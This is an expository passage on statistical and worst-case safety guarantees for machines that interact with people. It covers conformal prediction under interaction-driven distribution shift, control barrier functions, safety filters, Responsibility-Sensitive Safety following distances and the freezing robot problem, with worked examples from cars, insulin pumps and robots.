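Needless interventions can be much more dangerous in a car, because sudden braking on a motorway may cause a rear-end collision. This helps explain why Ford's automatic braking has a high confidence threshold. But a car can ease off the accelerator on weaker evidence, since this does little harm if the forecast is wrong, and brake hard only if the danger becomes clearer.

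## Statistical guarantees when people react to the machine

A warning based on a forecast is only as reliable as the region around the forecast. The dropout intervals in Dong and colleagues' flowpipe have no proof that they contain the wearer's glucose as often as they should. Conformal prediction, which builds its regions from past prediction errors, provides such a proof for any forecaster. The proof assumes that people will keep behaving as they did when engineers recorded those errors, but a machine that acts on its forecasts can change their behaviour.

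### A radius from ranked errors

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, keeps some recorded cases out of training and uses them only to measure errors. Suppose a network forecasts glucose 30 minutes ahead. Engineers take one forecast from each of 99 randomly chosen wearers and note how far it was from the wearer's actual glucose. They use the 95th smallest of these errors, say 28 mg/dL, as the radius of the region. If the forecast for the next wearer is 105 mg/dL, the region runs from 77 to 133.

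This region has a 95% chance of containing the next wearer's glucose. With the new wearer there are 100 errors, one of them still unknown. Since all 100 people came from the same random selection, the unknown error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, ignoring ties. It fits inside the radius if its rank is 95 or lower, which has a probability of 95/100. For n calibration errors and a tolerated failure rate α, the rank to use is

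k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 19 errors and α = 5%, k is 19, so the radius is the largest error. With 18 errors, k is also 19, but there is no 19th error. The new error has a 1 in 19 chance (5.3%) of being larger than all 18 others, so a radius equal to the largest recorded error would fail more than 5% of the time. Only an infinite radius satisfies the guarantee. A 1% failure rate needs at least 99 cases, and a 0.1% rate needs 999.

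As Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, the proof makes no assumption about the forecaster or the shape of the errors. With a poor forecaster, the regions are wide. The proof does assume exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration cases and new cases would not change their joint probability. Independent cases from one population are exchangeable. If the engineers had taken all 99 forecasts from one wearer with very regular habits, the radius could be far too small for everyone else.

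The 95% is also an average over possible calibration sets. Some sets of 99 wearers happen to have small errors, and about 1 set in 40 gives a radius that covers less than 90% of future cases. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) uses an exact formula for this variation, based on the Beta distribution. Engineers can use it to choose a stricter rank in advance.

### From a radius to a plan or a warning

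To bound the error in forecasting a pedestrian's whole path, engineers can use the largest error at any moment as the error for that path. One radius then covers all the moments together, whereas ten separate intervals that are each right 95% of the time may all be right less often. If a car must stay 0.8 metres from a pedestrian and the radius is 0.5 metres, its planner keeps the car 1.3 metres from the predicted position at every moment. As long as the planner can find such a route, the car comes too close only if the pedestrian strays more than 0.5 metres from the predicted position.

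Conformal prediction can also check requirements written in signal temporal logic (STL). *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) describes a direct and an indirect method. The direct method calibrates the robustness degree. Suppose the lowest glucose value in a 30-minute forecast is 88, so the predicted robustness of "always above 70" is 88 − 70 = 18. For each of 99 past forecasts, engineers subtract the actual robustness from the predicted one. If the 95th smallest difference is 14, the actual robustness of the new forecast should be at least 18 − 14 = 4, and the monitor reports that the requirement will hold. If the forecast low were 80, the bound would be −4 and the monitor would issue a warning.

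The indirect method builds regions for the future glucose values and then finds the lowest robustness inside them. The same regions work for any requirement, but they also have to cover errors that do not matter, such as glucose ending up higher than forecast when the danger is low glucose. With the direct method, engineers must calculate a new set of differences for each requirement, but they can use the same recordings and do not have to retrain the forecaster.

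### What the 95% is an average over

Conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage, which, like calibration, is an average over the whole population. Barber and colleagues describe a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but could be wrong for every patient under 25.

A guarantee that holds on average can also fail in dangerous situations. Suppose 100 of 10,000 glucose windows contain a hazard. A 5% failure rate allows about 500 wrong bounds, so the direct monitor could miss all 100 hazards without violating its guarantee. One solution is to calibrate on hazards alone. Engineers collect 99 recorded lows, calculate the robustness that the forecaster predicted before each one, and warn whenever a new prediction is no higher than the 95th smallest of these values. The monitor then catches at least 95% of lows on average. A 95% guarantee needs at least 19 recorded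 hazards of the right kind, which are easy to collect for mild hypoglycaemia but hard to collect for stationary cars on a motorway at night.

Long journeys need far more data than short ones. An hour contains 720 forecasts of 5 seconds each, and at 95% coverage about 36 will fail. To guarantee with 95% probability that none fails, engineers could use the Bonferroni correction, which would require at least 14,399 calibration cases. They could instead treat each recorded hour as a single case, and 19 hours would be enough. The radius would then be the largest error in any of those hours, which may be too large for the car to make progress in traffic.

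Patients would prefer conditional coverage, a 95% chance for someone with exactly their age, weight and recent glucose. Barber and colleagues restate a proof by Vovk (2012) and by Lei and Wasserman (2014) that no useful method can provide it under three conditions:

- The guarantee has to hold whatever the true distribution of people and outcomes is.
- It has to hold at almost every exact combination of characteristics.
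- The method has only a finite number of cases.

The expected width of the region is then infinite for almost everyone whose exact characteristics have zero probability, as any exact value of a continuous measurement such as weight does. The recordings contain nobody identical to this patient, so without an assumption that similar people have similar outcomes, the patient's outcome could differ from all of theirs.

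Engineers can make progress by relaxing a condition. They can calibrate separately for adults and children, since each category has positive probability, if they have at least 19 cases of each. If they assume that outcomes change smoothly with age and weight, they can achieve conditional coverage in the limit as the amount of data grows. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) also distinguishes coverage for a particular patient from coverage given a particular calibration set. Researchers have pursued the latter without assumptions about the distribution.

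One compromise is to require 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least 10% of the population, without specifying the groups. Regions with 99.5% overall coverage achieve this, because even if all the failures fall in one such group, they affect at most 5% of it. This crude solution needs at least 199 cases and much wider regions, but Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better. Narrower regions are possible if the guarantee covers only certain groups, such as patients similar to the one in question.

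An insulin pump is used by the same person every day, whereas a car usually encounters each pedestrian only once, so the pump can also be calibrated on its wearer's own past data. The resulting guarantee holds on average over that wearer's days, provided their habits do not change.

### When the machine changes the behaviour

Interaction-driven distribution shift is a change in people's behaviour caused by a change in the machine's behaviour. Suppose engineers record pedestrians while a car drives past at 10 km/h, and calculate a radius of 0.5 metres around the forecast position. This small radius allows the planner to choose a speed of 40 km/h. Some pedestrians who would have kept walking now jump back or run, and end up more than 0.5 metres from the forecast. The recordings and the new encounters are no longer exchangeable, so the 95% guarantee no longer applies.

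The same can happen with an insulin pump. Engineers might calibrate its glucose forecasts while wearers announce nearly every meal, then release software that handles unannounced meals better. Wearers who notice may stop announcing meals. A radius of 28 mg/dL would then be far too small, because an unannounced meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate can raise glucose by about 180 mg/dL.

If the recordings already include some of the new behaviour, engineers can give those cases more weight. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) uses this method when an agent's own actions change the data. Suppose the car approached quickly in 10% of the recorded encounters and will do so in 50% of future ones. Each fast encounter then gets a weight of 5 and each slow one a weight of 0.56. This works if people respond to a given approach as they did before. It cannot help if the car has never approached quickly, because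 there are no fast encounters to weight.

### A margin for people's reactions

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025), by Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, deals with behaviour that is missing from the recordings. The method changes the car's plan in rounds and limits each change according to how strongly people could react:

1. Engineers choose an initial radius r₀ that is large enough for the first plan. In the running example it is 2 metres.
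2. The car drives many times with this plan, and the engineers record how far pedestrians stray from their predicted paths.
3. The engineers rank the errors and choose a calibrated radius q₀ for this plan. To be 95% confident of covering at least 90% of encounters, they use the 939th smallest of 1,000 errors, whereas the basic method would use the 901st.
4. They add a margin for the change to the next plan, β × (change in the car's actions). The number β is the most that a pedestrian's path can shift for each unit of change.
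5. The car drives with the new radius r₁, and the process repeats from step 2.

The margin in step 4 depends on the new plan, which depends on the new radius, which includes the margin. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues solve this by assuming that a small change in the radius also changes the plan by a limited amount. Multiplying that limit by β gives a number κ, and the condition becomes

r₁ ≥ q₀ + κ·|r₁ − r₀|

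If q₀ is no larger than r₀, the smallest safe radius is

r₁ = (q₀ + κ·r₀) / (1 + κ)

With r₀ = 2 metres, q₀ = 0.8 and κ = 0.5, this gives 1.2 metres. The radius has changed by 0.8 metres, so reactions can add at most 0.4 metres to the measured error of 0.8. If the engineers had cut the radius straight to 0.8 metres, the change would have been 1.2 metres, and the errors could have grown to 1.4.

If the recorded errors are larger than the current radius, the radius has to grow, which changes the plan and may increase the errors again. With a current radius of 1.2 metres and new errors of 1.3 metres, the next radius is 1.4 metres if κ is 0.5 but 2.2 metres if κ is 0.9. If κ is 1 or more, no larger radius satisfies the condition. The proof that the radius settles requires κ to be below one third.

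The guarantee applies to every round, including those before the radius settles. With 95% confidence, the next plan maintains the required distance in at least 90% of encounters, if the bounds are correct and the planner can find a route. The 95% applies to each round separately, so the guaranteed probability that all plans over 20 rounds reach the 90% level is only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

A 10% failure rate would be intolerable on a real road, and guaranteeing a lower rate takes much more data. The correction in step 3 requires at least 150 drives per round for 90% coverage and about 1.5 million for 99.9%. The formula Binny and Dixit use would reduce the 1.5 million to about 3,000, which is still a lot of drives to record after every change of plan.

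### Results with simulated pedestrians and quadcopters

In the pedestrian test, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues deliberately used a forecaster that did not account for the simulated pedestrian's tendency to move away from the car. Their method reduced the radius to about 0.78 metres and kept coverage at or above the 90% target. When they recalibrated every round but left out the margin, coverage fell almost to zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the radius had settled. Calibrating only once, at the start, gave a radius of about 0.54 metres and coverage near zero.

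These coverage failures were not necessarily collisions, because the simulated pedestrian always backs away from the car, and leaving the predicted region often means moving to safety. A real pedestrian may instead speed up to get across first.

The second test had a quadcopter flying among five others. Over five rounds the radius fell from 8 metres to about 1 metre, with coverage above 90% and no collisions. The three simpler methods also had no collisions. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other quadcopters' behaviour, which hardly changed with the plan because they had all been trained to avoid one another. The test shows that the method can reduce excessive caution, but it is weak evidence that the margin prevents accidents. It also used κ = 0.6, above the one-third limit, so there was no proof that the radius would settle, although it did.

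### Whether anyone could know the bounds

The guarantee relies on β, a claim about people. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive β from limits on how much a pedestrian's next position can depend on their current position and on the car's position and actions. Small differences can compound at every step, so the formula soon gives enormous values. The car can never push their simulated pedestrian faster than 1 metre per second, yet the formula allows a change of 1 metre per second in the car's speed to shift that pedestrian by about 190 metres within 5 seconds, even if the two stay at least 0.8 metres apart.

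They acknowledge that the formula can be far too cautious and suggest estimating β from data. Engineers would try several radii, observe the resulting paths and use the steepest change they find. In a simulator, engineers can replay the same pedestrian with the same intentions and random choices while changing only the car. On a street, they can compare groups of people but cannot see what one person would have done had the car driven differently. They would also have to try the bolder plans on real pedestrians to find out whether those plans are safe.

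People's decisions also conflict with the assumption that small causes have proportionally small effects. A pedestrian who is undecided between crossing and waiting may cross because the car arrives 0.1 seconds later. After 5 seconds of walking at 1.4 metres per second, they are 7 metres from where they would have been had they waited. A bound that allows for this must permit a 7-metre shift after a tiny change in the car's plan, which would make the radius too large to be useful on most streets.

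The probability of crossing may change more smoothly than any one person's path. Zgonnikov and colleagues estimate that brief braking by an oncoming car would change the decisions of only about 12 in 100 undecided drivers. A bound on the share of people who change their minds is therefore more believable than a bound on every path, and experiments could estimate that share. However, 12% already exceeds the 10% failure rate the method allows, so the forecast would have to include both decisions.

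The initial radius poses a similar problem. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest starting with one large enough to be valid for any plan the car might follow. A person who was forecast to stand still but ran at 4 metres per second would be 20 metres from the forecast position after 5 seconds. With that radius, a car could not drive down an ordinary street, so it could not collect the recordings that would justify a smaller one. Starting with a slow car and a safety driver would be more practical, but the first radius would then rest on judgement or earlier recordings.

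### Recalibrating until the behaviour settles

Binny and Dixit approach the problem from the other end. Their simulated vehicle starts with no margin at all, records its interactions, calibrates a radius and drives again. To avoid abrupt changes, the software moves only part of the way to each new radius:

new radius = (1 − γ) × old radius + γ × calibrated radius

With γ = 0.8, an old radius of 0 and a calibrated radius of 1 metre, the next radius is 0.8 metres. The process stops when the radius barely changes, because the other vehicles' behaviour should then have stopped changing too. The safety guarantee applies only at this fixed point, not in earlier rounds. With no margin, 43% of the two-vehicle runs ended in a collision. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction between methods that prove convergence and methods that prove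 coverage after each update.

The proof of convergence requires each round's change in behaviour to be smaller than the last. It assumes that a small average shift in behaviour causes only a small change in the calibrated radius, which is doubtful when people choose between distinct actions. Suppose 95.1% of pedestrians stay within 0.5 metres of the forecast and the rest end up 10 metres away. If another 0.2% switch to the distant position, the average shift is about 2 centimetres, but the radius needed to cover 95% of pedestrians increases from 0.5 to 10 metres.

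Binny and Dixit compared one large calibration with several smaller ones, and with a version that also retrained the forecaster in each round. A miss is a position outside its predicted region, and a success is a run in which the vehicle reached its goal in time without a collision:

| | Misses, two vehicles (15% allowed) | Successes, two vehicles | Misses, three vehicles (10% allowed) | Successes, three vehicles |
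|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regions | – | 57% | – | 24.5% |
| One calibration | 0.3% | 90.5% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Repeated calibration | 12.4% | 96.5% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Repeated calibration and retraining | 4.1% | 97% | 7.1% | 97% |

A single calibration was much too cautious with two vehicles and much too optimistic with three, so engineers cannot correct for interaction by assuming it always increases errors. With two vehicles, the repeated methods succeeded more often because they avoided deadlocks, not because they avoided collisions. They had one and three collisions in 200 runs, while the single calibration had none. With three vehicles, repeated calibration without retraining slightly exceeded its allowance. Its regions also began to change again when Binny and Dixit ran more rounds, which suggests the condition for convergence did not hold.

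### Synthetic errors for new conditions

Behaviour can change for reasons unrelated to the car, such as heavier traffic or fog. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) handle such changes with a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to generate realistic data by removing noise. They train it to generate forecast errors for specific conditions, such as a given traffic density. The car measures the current conditions, generates hundreds of synthetic errors and uses them to set its radius. It then adds a margin for the difference between synthetic and real errors.

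Estimating that margin requires some real errors from the same conditions. Where there are none, Rahaman and colleagues use errors from the most similar conditions they have seen, which works only if behaviour changes gradually between conditions.

The tests used two simulated obstacles in a two-lane corridor under ten sets of conditions, five of which the diffusion model had trained on. With the margin, coverage stayed at its 90% target in all ten and there were almost no collisions. Using a fixed set of calibration errors instead led to frequent collisions when the car planned its whole route at the start, and to fewer when it kept replanning. Generating 500 to 1,000 errors and planning took less than half a second, but each simulation step represents only an eighth of a second, so the method may need to be faster for real use.

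Rahaman and colleagues leave changes caused by the car's own behaviour to future work. Engineers could perhaps add the car's speed to the conditions, but the diffusion model would still need examples of people reacting to a fast car.

### Radii that adapt during use

Adaptive conformal methods change the radius after every forecast. A simple rule is

new radius = old radius + γ × (miss − α)

where "miss" is 1 if the person left the region and 0 if they did not. With α = 10% and γ = 0.1 metres, each miss widens the radius by 9 centimetres and each success narrows it by 1. Adding up all the changes over T forecasts gives

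share of misses = α + (final radius − initial radius) / (γT)

If no error ever exceeds 3 metres, the radius cannot grow much beyond 3 metres. The last term is then at most about 3 percentage points after 1,000 forecasts and 0.3 after 10,000. This bound follows from simple arithmetic and does not assume exchangeability, so it holds however people react to the machine.

But the guarantee covers only the average over time. A robot could meet its 90% target by being right for nine minutes in an empty corridor and wrong for one minute in a crowd. The radius also grows slowly. If people suddenly start straying a metre further from their forecasts, the rule adds that metre only after 12 misses in a row.

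Li, Guo and Li (2026) measured such a lapse in *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*. They trained a simulated robot in ordinary crowds, then tested it with groups that crossed its route quickly from both sides. The prediction regions were meant to contain 90% of people's positions one step ahead, but 10 seconds into the runs, circular regions contained only 52%. Ellipses stretched in the direction of recent errors contained 74% and were much smaller in area. Li and colleagues had capped the size of the regions so that the robot could still move, and they note that the nominal guarantee does not hold with this cap. The robot using ellipses still collided in 21% of these runs, compared with 27% for the best earlier method.

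Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoNav*, instead let the regions grow and check each plan against them before the robot moves. If the plan fails the check, the robot tries slowing, turning or braking. Their theorem limits the share of moments at which the robot is too close to someone:

share too close ≤ δ + r_T + share with an undetected person + share with no safe action found

Here δ is the target failure rate. The term r_T shrinks as the number of steps T grows, but only about as fast as 1/log T. If its tuning constant is 1, r_T is still about 13 percentage points after 180,000 steps, or an hour at 50 steps a second. The last two terms have no upper bound, so the theorem guarantees very little in a dense crowd where the robot often finds no safe action.

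In simulated crowds of 12, the CoCoNav robot reached its goal in at least 80% of runs and collided in at most 10%. An earlier adaptive method repeatedly expanded its regions without limit when behaviour changed, and the robot using it often ran out of time. Each setting had only ten runs, so one collision changes the collision rate by 10 percentage points.

### Simulated and recorded people

None of these tests measured how often the regions contained real people who were reacting to the machine. Mirzaeedodangeh, Binny, Rahaman and their colleagues tested only with software agents. Guo and colleagues trained their forecaster on the ETH and UCY recordings of real pedestrians, but the crowds in their measured tests were simulated. They also ran their system on a four-legged robot, and Li and colleagues ran theirs on a small wheeled one. These demonstrations show that the software can run on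 a physical robot, but neither group reported coverage or collision figures for them.

Recordings alone cannot fill this gap, since recorded pedestrians cannot react. Engineers could run a car with a safety driver, using a cautious plan on some randomly chosen days and a slightly faster one on others. They would calibrate the regions on the cautious days and count how many pedestrians left them on the faster days. The difference would directly measure the shift on that street, though only for those two plans and for people not yet used to the car.

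## Worst-case guarantees and safety filters

A worst-case guarantee covers every action in the set of human actions that engineers choose to allow for, however often people take it. If the set includes walking in any direction at up to 1.5 metres per second, the guarantee covers a pedestrian who changes course because of the machine and one who ignores it, but not one who runs.

The set cannot simply include everything a person might do. Suppose the wearer of an insulin pump has a glucose level of 120 mg/dL and announces a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate, which would raise it by 180. Each unit of insulin lowers it by 30. If the wearer eats the whole meal, the pump must give at least 4 units to stop glucose settling above 180. If they eat nothing, any dose over 1.7 units takes glucose below 70, so no dose is safe in both cases. If the engineers assume that the wearer will eat at least 24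 grams, a dose of 4 units meets both limits, but the guarantee no longer covers someone who eats less.

### Reachable sets

A reachable set contains every state the system could be in at a given time under the permitted actions. For the walking pedestrian, it is a circle with a radius of 3 metres after 2 seconds. If the engineers also allow for running at 4 metres per second, the radius is 8 metres and the area is about seven times as large. A car's plan is safe if the car stays outside the circle at every moment.

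This check assumes that the car sticks to one plan. To allow for a machine that reacts, engineers work backwards from failure. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, define the maximal safe set as all the states from which some way of controlling the machine avoids failure forever. They use a margin g(x), which is negative in a failure, such as when a racing car has left the track. Bajcsy and Fisac treat the person as an opponent, which gives

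V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u_M of [ min over u_H of V(next state) ] }

V(x) is the smallest margin that ever occurs if the machine takes the best action at every step and the person then takes the worst permitted one. The safe set contains every state where V is zero or more. In the opening example, the car approaching a stopped lorry can brake at 6 metres per second squared, so at speed v it is in the safe set if it is at least v²/12 metres away. At 30 metres per second, that distance is 75 metres, so a car 74 metres away is already outside the safe set.

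Most problems have no such simple answer, so software must calculate V on a grid of states. With 100 values for each quantity, three quantities, such as a gap and two speeds, need a million grid points, and six need a trillion. Oh and colleagues report that neural networks can approximate V for tens and even hundreds of quantities. However, the approximation can be wrong near the edge of the safe set, where small errors matter most.

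### The barrier condition

A control barrier function lets a machine test its next action for safety without searching through possible futures. It is a function h(x) that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to Mitio Nagumo's work in the 1940s. Nagumo showed that a system stays in the safe set if h never decreases at the boundary, meaning dh/dt ≥ 0 wherever h = 0. This condition doesn't restrict how the system approaches the boundary. Requiring dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere would be too strict, because a car could then never get closer to an obstacle.

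The modern condition lets h fall, but more and more slowly as it nears zero:

dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

Here α is any increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh, where γ is a positive number. Multiplying the condition by e^(γt), which is always positive, gives

d/dt [e^(γt)·h] = e^(γt)·(dh/dt + γh) ≥ 0

So e^(γt)·h never decreases, which means h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−γt). If h starts above zero, it stays above zero. If sensor noise or a gust of wind pushes the system out of the safe set, h becomes negative and the condition forces it to rise.

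A person's actions enter through dh/dt. Suppose a robot moves towards a person at speed v and has to stay at least 0.5 metres away, so h is the gap d minus 0.5. If the person may approach at any speed up to w, the gap can shrink at a rate of v + w, and the condition becomes

v ≤ γ·(d − 0.5) − w

With γ at 1 per second, the robot's highest permitted speeds in metres per second are as follows. A negative speed means the robot has to back away.

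| Gap | Person stands still (w = 0) | Person may walk (w = 1) | Person may run (w = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| 2.5 m | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| 1.5 m | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| 0.5 m | 0 | −1 | −4 |

A robot that can reverse at 1 metre per second can satisfy the condition for a walking person if the floor behind it is clear, but not for a runner, or for a walker when there is a wall behind the robot. If the safe set contains a state where no available action satisfies the condition, h is not a valid barrier function and the proof does not apply.

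### Changing an action as little as possible

A safety filter takes the action that a person or program proposes and alters it only if it could lead to an unsafe state. With a barrier function, the filter solves

minimise |u − proposed action|², subject to dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

At a gap of 2.5 metres from a person who may walk, a robot that proposes 0.8 metres per second keeps that speed, while one that proposes 1.5 slows to 1. If the robot also proposes to move sideways at 0.5, the filter doesn't change the sideways movement. When the machine's action affects dh/dt linearly, as in the equation that adds human and machine inputs, finding the smallest change that meets the safety condition is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve many times a second. Which change is "smallest" depends on how engineers compare different controls. If they count a degree of steering as a small change, the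 filter will swerve where another would brake.

The last-resort filter that Oh and colleagues describe does not intervene until V reaches zero, then takes over completely with the safest available action. This gives the driver the most freedom beforehand, but the takeover can be abrupt. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) brings this approach, barrier functions and several other methods into one framework.

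Oh and colleagues compared the two kinds of intervention in a racing simulator with 83 people. Their filter learned V by driving in the simulator, without equations for the car, and made small, early corrections to the driver's steering and pedals. It improved safety and satisfaction compared with driving without help, and did not reduce the drivers' sense of control or comfort. It also improved the sense of control, comfort and satisfaction compared with the last-resort filter, and was at least as robust. This is good evidence that early, gentle corrections are easier to accept than last-resort ones. But racing drivers concentrate hard, and the study does not show how someone looking at a phone would respond. Because V is learned, there is also no proof that the filter is safe in every state.

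A filter protects only against dangers represented in its state. In the Philadelphia crash, the Ford's automatic braking system registered the stationary Hyundai only when it was about 13 metres away, far too late to stop. Until then, even a perfect filter using that system's data would have treated the lane as clear.

### A following distance with a proof

Mobileye, a maker of driver assistance technology, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules for self-driving cars. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) set a target of at most one fatal accident per billion hours of driving. They estimated that proving a car met this target by test driving would take about 30 billion miles, and that any change to the software would mean starting again.

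They also pointed out that no car can be guaranteed to avoid every crash, because a car surrounded by others cannot stop them all from driving into it. RSS therefore aims to guarantee that the car never causes an accident. It is based on the legal duty to take reasonable care, which lets drivers make reasonable assumptions about each other.

The simplest rule is not to hit the car in front. The required gap is

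d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars. In the worst case, the front car brakes at its limit b_f while the rear car accelerates at a for the response time ρ, then brakes at only b_r. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers, and the last is the front car's stopping distance. Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, the response time is 1 second, a is 2 metres per second squared, b_r is 4 and b_f is 8. Then

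d = 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres

If the gap falls below d, the rear car must brake at b_r or harder once the response time is over, until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof takes these episodes in turn. A collision cannot happen while the gap is safe, and when the gap first becomes unsafe, there is still just enough room for the required response. A rear car that follows this rule therefore cannot hit the front car, provided the front car stays within the assumed braking limit and does not reverse.

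Changing one assumption at a time changes the required gap considerably:

| Assumption | Required gap |
|---|---|
| Original values | 56.5 m |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 61.5 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 81.5 m |
| Rear car can be relied on to brake at 6 m/s² | 36.3 m |
| Response takes 2 seconds | 91 m |

If the rear car keeps the original gap and the front car brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, the rear car can follow every rule and still hit the front car at 6.3 metres per second (23 km/h). The response time matters even more if the rear driver is a person. Someone who looks up from a phone and brakes after 4 seconds, without accelerating first, hits the stopped car at 19.7 metres per second, almost full speed.

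Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the front car's maximum braking is unknown, so the rear car has to use an assumed limit. A high limit covers more cases but makes the rear car drive very defensively, so they want regulators to set the values. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving as dependent on what a society accepts. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, to confirm the safety of the rules for driving along a lane. This rules out mistakes in the mathematics, but it cannot establish how people brake.

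Real drivers often leave less room. Even at 5 metres per second (18 km/h), the original values require a gap of 10.6 metres, while drivers cutting in front of Waymo's cars left a median of 7.6 metres. Under RSS, a driver who cuts in recklessly is responsible for the result, but the car behind must still avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. The proof does not guarantee that it can. *Vision Zero* (2019), which adapts RSS to assist human drivers, likewise guarantees safety when everyone complies.

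Another approach applies the same principle to reachable sets, which contain the positions other road users could reach. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes software that calculates these sets, excluding behaviour for which the other road users alone would be to blame. This makes the sets small enough for normal driving. However, the safety proof may not cover a pedestrian who runs across against a red light, though the car should still brake.

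### The freezing robot

A robot that plans for everything people could do may be unable to move forward. *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015) calls this the freezing robot problem. Once a scene is complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. At 0.8 people per square metre, each person has 1.25 square metres of floor on average. If each may walk in any direction at 1.5 metres per second, the areas of their reachable sets add up to the area of the whole floor after 0.4 seconds.

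Better forecasts of each person's path do not solve the problem by themselves. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) reports the argument that a robot can freeze even with a perfect forecast of everyone's path. If five people walked abreast down a corridor towards a robot and kept to their paths, the robot could not get through. In practice, two of them would move apart as it approached, but a forecast that doesn't account for the robot's presence would not include this gap.

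The 2015 study used 488 runs in real crowds to test forecasts in which people and the robot make room for each other. The best version performed about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control, at densities close to 0.8 people per square metre. A planner that did not account for this cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A simpler planner that only reacted to nearby obstacles failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

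Assuming that people will cooperate removes many human actions from the permitted set, including some that people do take. For example, someone reading a message may not move aside for a robot. The robot can allow for this by edging forward and continuing only if a gap opens, but it needs enough space to stop if none does.

*Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts where pedestrians will go, marks the zone where the robot could freeze or be in people's way, and steers the robot around it. In difficult indoor tests, this reduced freezing by more than 80%. The method works only if there is a way round, so it suits a busy lobby better than the corridor.

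### Shrinking the margin with forecasts

Forecasts can also make a barrier function less cautious when a person is easy to predict. Like confidence-aware prediction, the method in Busellato, Cunico and colleagues' *Uncertainty Aware-Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (2025) leaves more room when the forecast is doubtful. A sensor tracks a worker's hand, and a neural network predicts its position over the next second, with a measure of uncertainty at each moment. The robot arm has to keep a distance of

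minimum distance + uncertainty in the direction of the hand

The software caps the second term at the size of the first, so the required distance can at most double. Busellato and colleagues tested this with a wooden hand that a second robot jerked upwards at up to 1 metre per second, and then with a human operator making similar movements. A violation is a moment when the robot was more than 10 millimetres too close:

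| | Violations per run, wooden hand | Violations per run, human operator |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier function using the hand's current position | 43 | 94.3 |
| With a forecast | 13.3 | 34.3 |
| With a forecast and its uncertainty | 0.2 | 2 |

The reduction is large, and the robot finished no later than with the other methods. But the human test had only three runs and one operator, who knew which movements to make. When Busellato and colleagues set the uncertainty term to zero, violations with the wooden hand rose from 0.2 to 7, which shows that the extra distance helped. The comparison did not include a barrier function with a fixed, wider margin, so it doesn't show whether the extra distance had to vary.

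The method gives up the worst-case guarantee in two ways. First, the network's 99% intervals contained the hand only 97.6% of the time, so the hand was outside them more than twice as often as it should have been. Second, the software can break the distance requirement, at a penalty, when the requirement would otherwise leave it with no solution. A robot that comes slightly too close is better than one whose controller stops working, but this means the method strongly favours keeping the robot away from the hand without proving that it will stay away.

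### Two safe commands and a collision

Shared control can create a danger that neither party intended. Many systems use linear blending, which takes a weighted average of the two commands:

blended command = K × human command + (1 − K) × machine command

Suppose an assisted wheelchair is heading for a pillar, and its centre has to pass at least 1 metre from the pillar's centre. The user steers to pass 1.5 metres to the left, and the software steers to pass 1.5 metres to the right. Both routes are safe, but averaging the two commands with equal weights sends the wheelchair straight at the pillar. It passes too close whenever the user's weight is between 17% and 83%. A weighted average of two safe commands is guaranteed to be safe only if every command between them is also safe.

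Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, says the fault arises because the software chooses its one best route without considering the user's command and only then averages the two. Trautman's alternative keeps several routes open and weighs agreement with the user, safety and efficiency together. For the wheelchair, it would choose the left route, which is also safe. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) adds that it can be very hard to predict when blending will cause a collision, so engineers cannot rely on a few tests to find the dangerous cases.

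Another solution is to blend first and filter afterwards. Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, did this for a robot arm under remote control. BarrierIK takes the blended target for the robot's hand and calculates joint angles that bring it close to that target while satisfying a barrier condition for every obstacle. Guler and colleagues compared it with a version that ignored obstacles and one that only added a penalty for getting close to them. In simulations without a human operator, the average number of collisions over 40 runs was:

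| | Reaching through a shelf | Moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles ignored | 44.1 | 13.4 |
| Penalty for getting close | 19.3 | 1.6 |
| BarrierIK | 16.8 | 2.1 |

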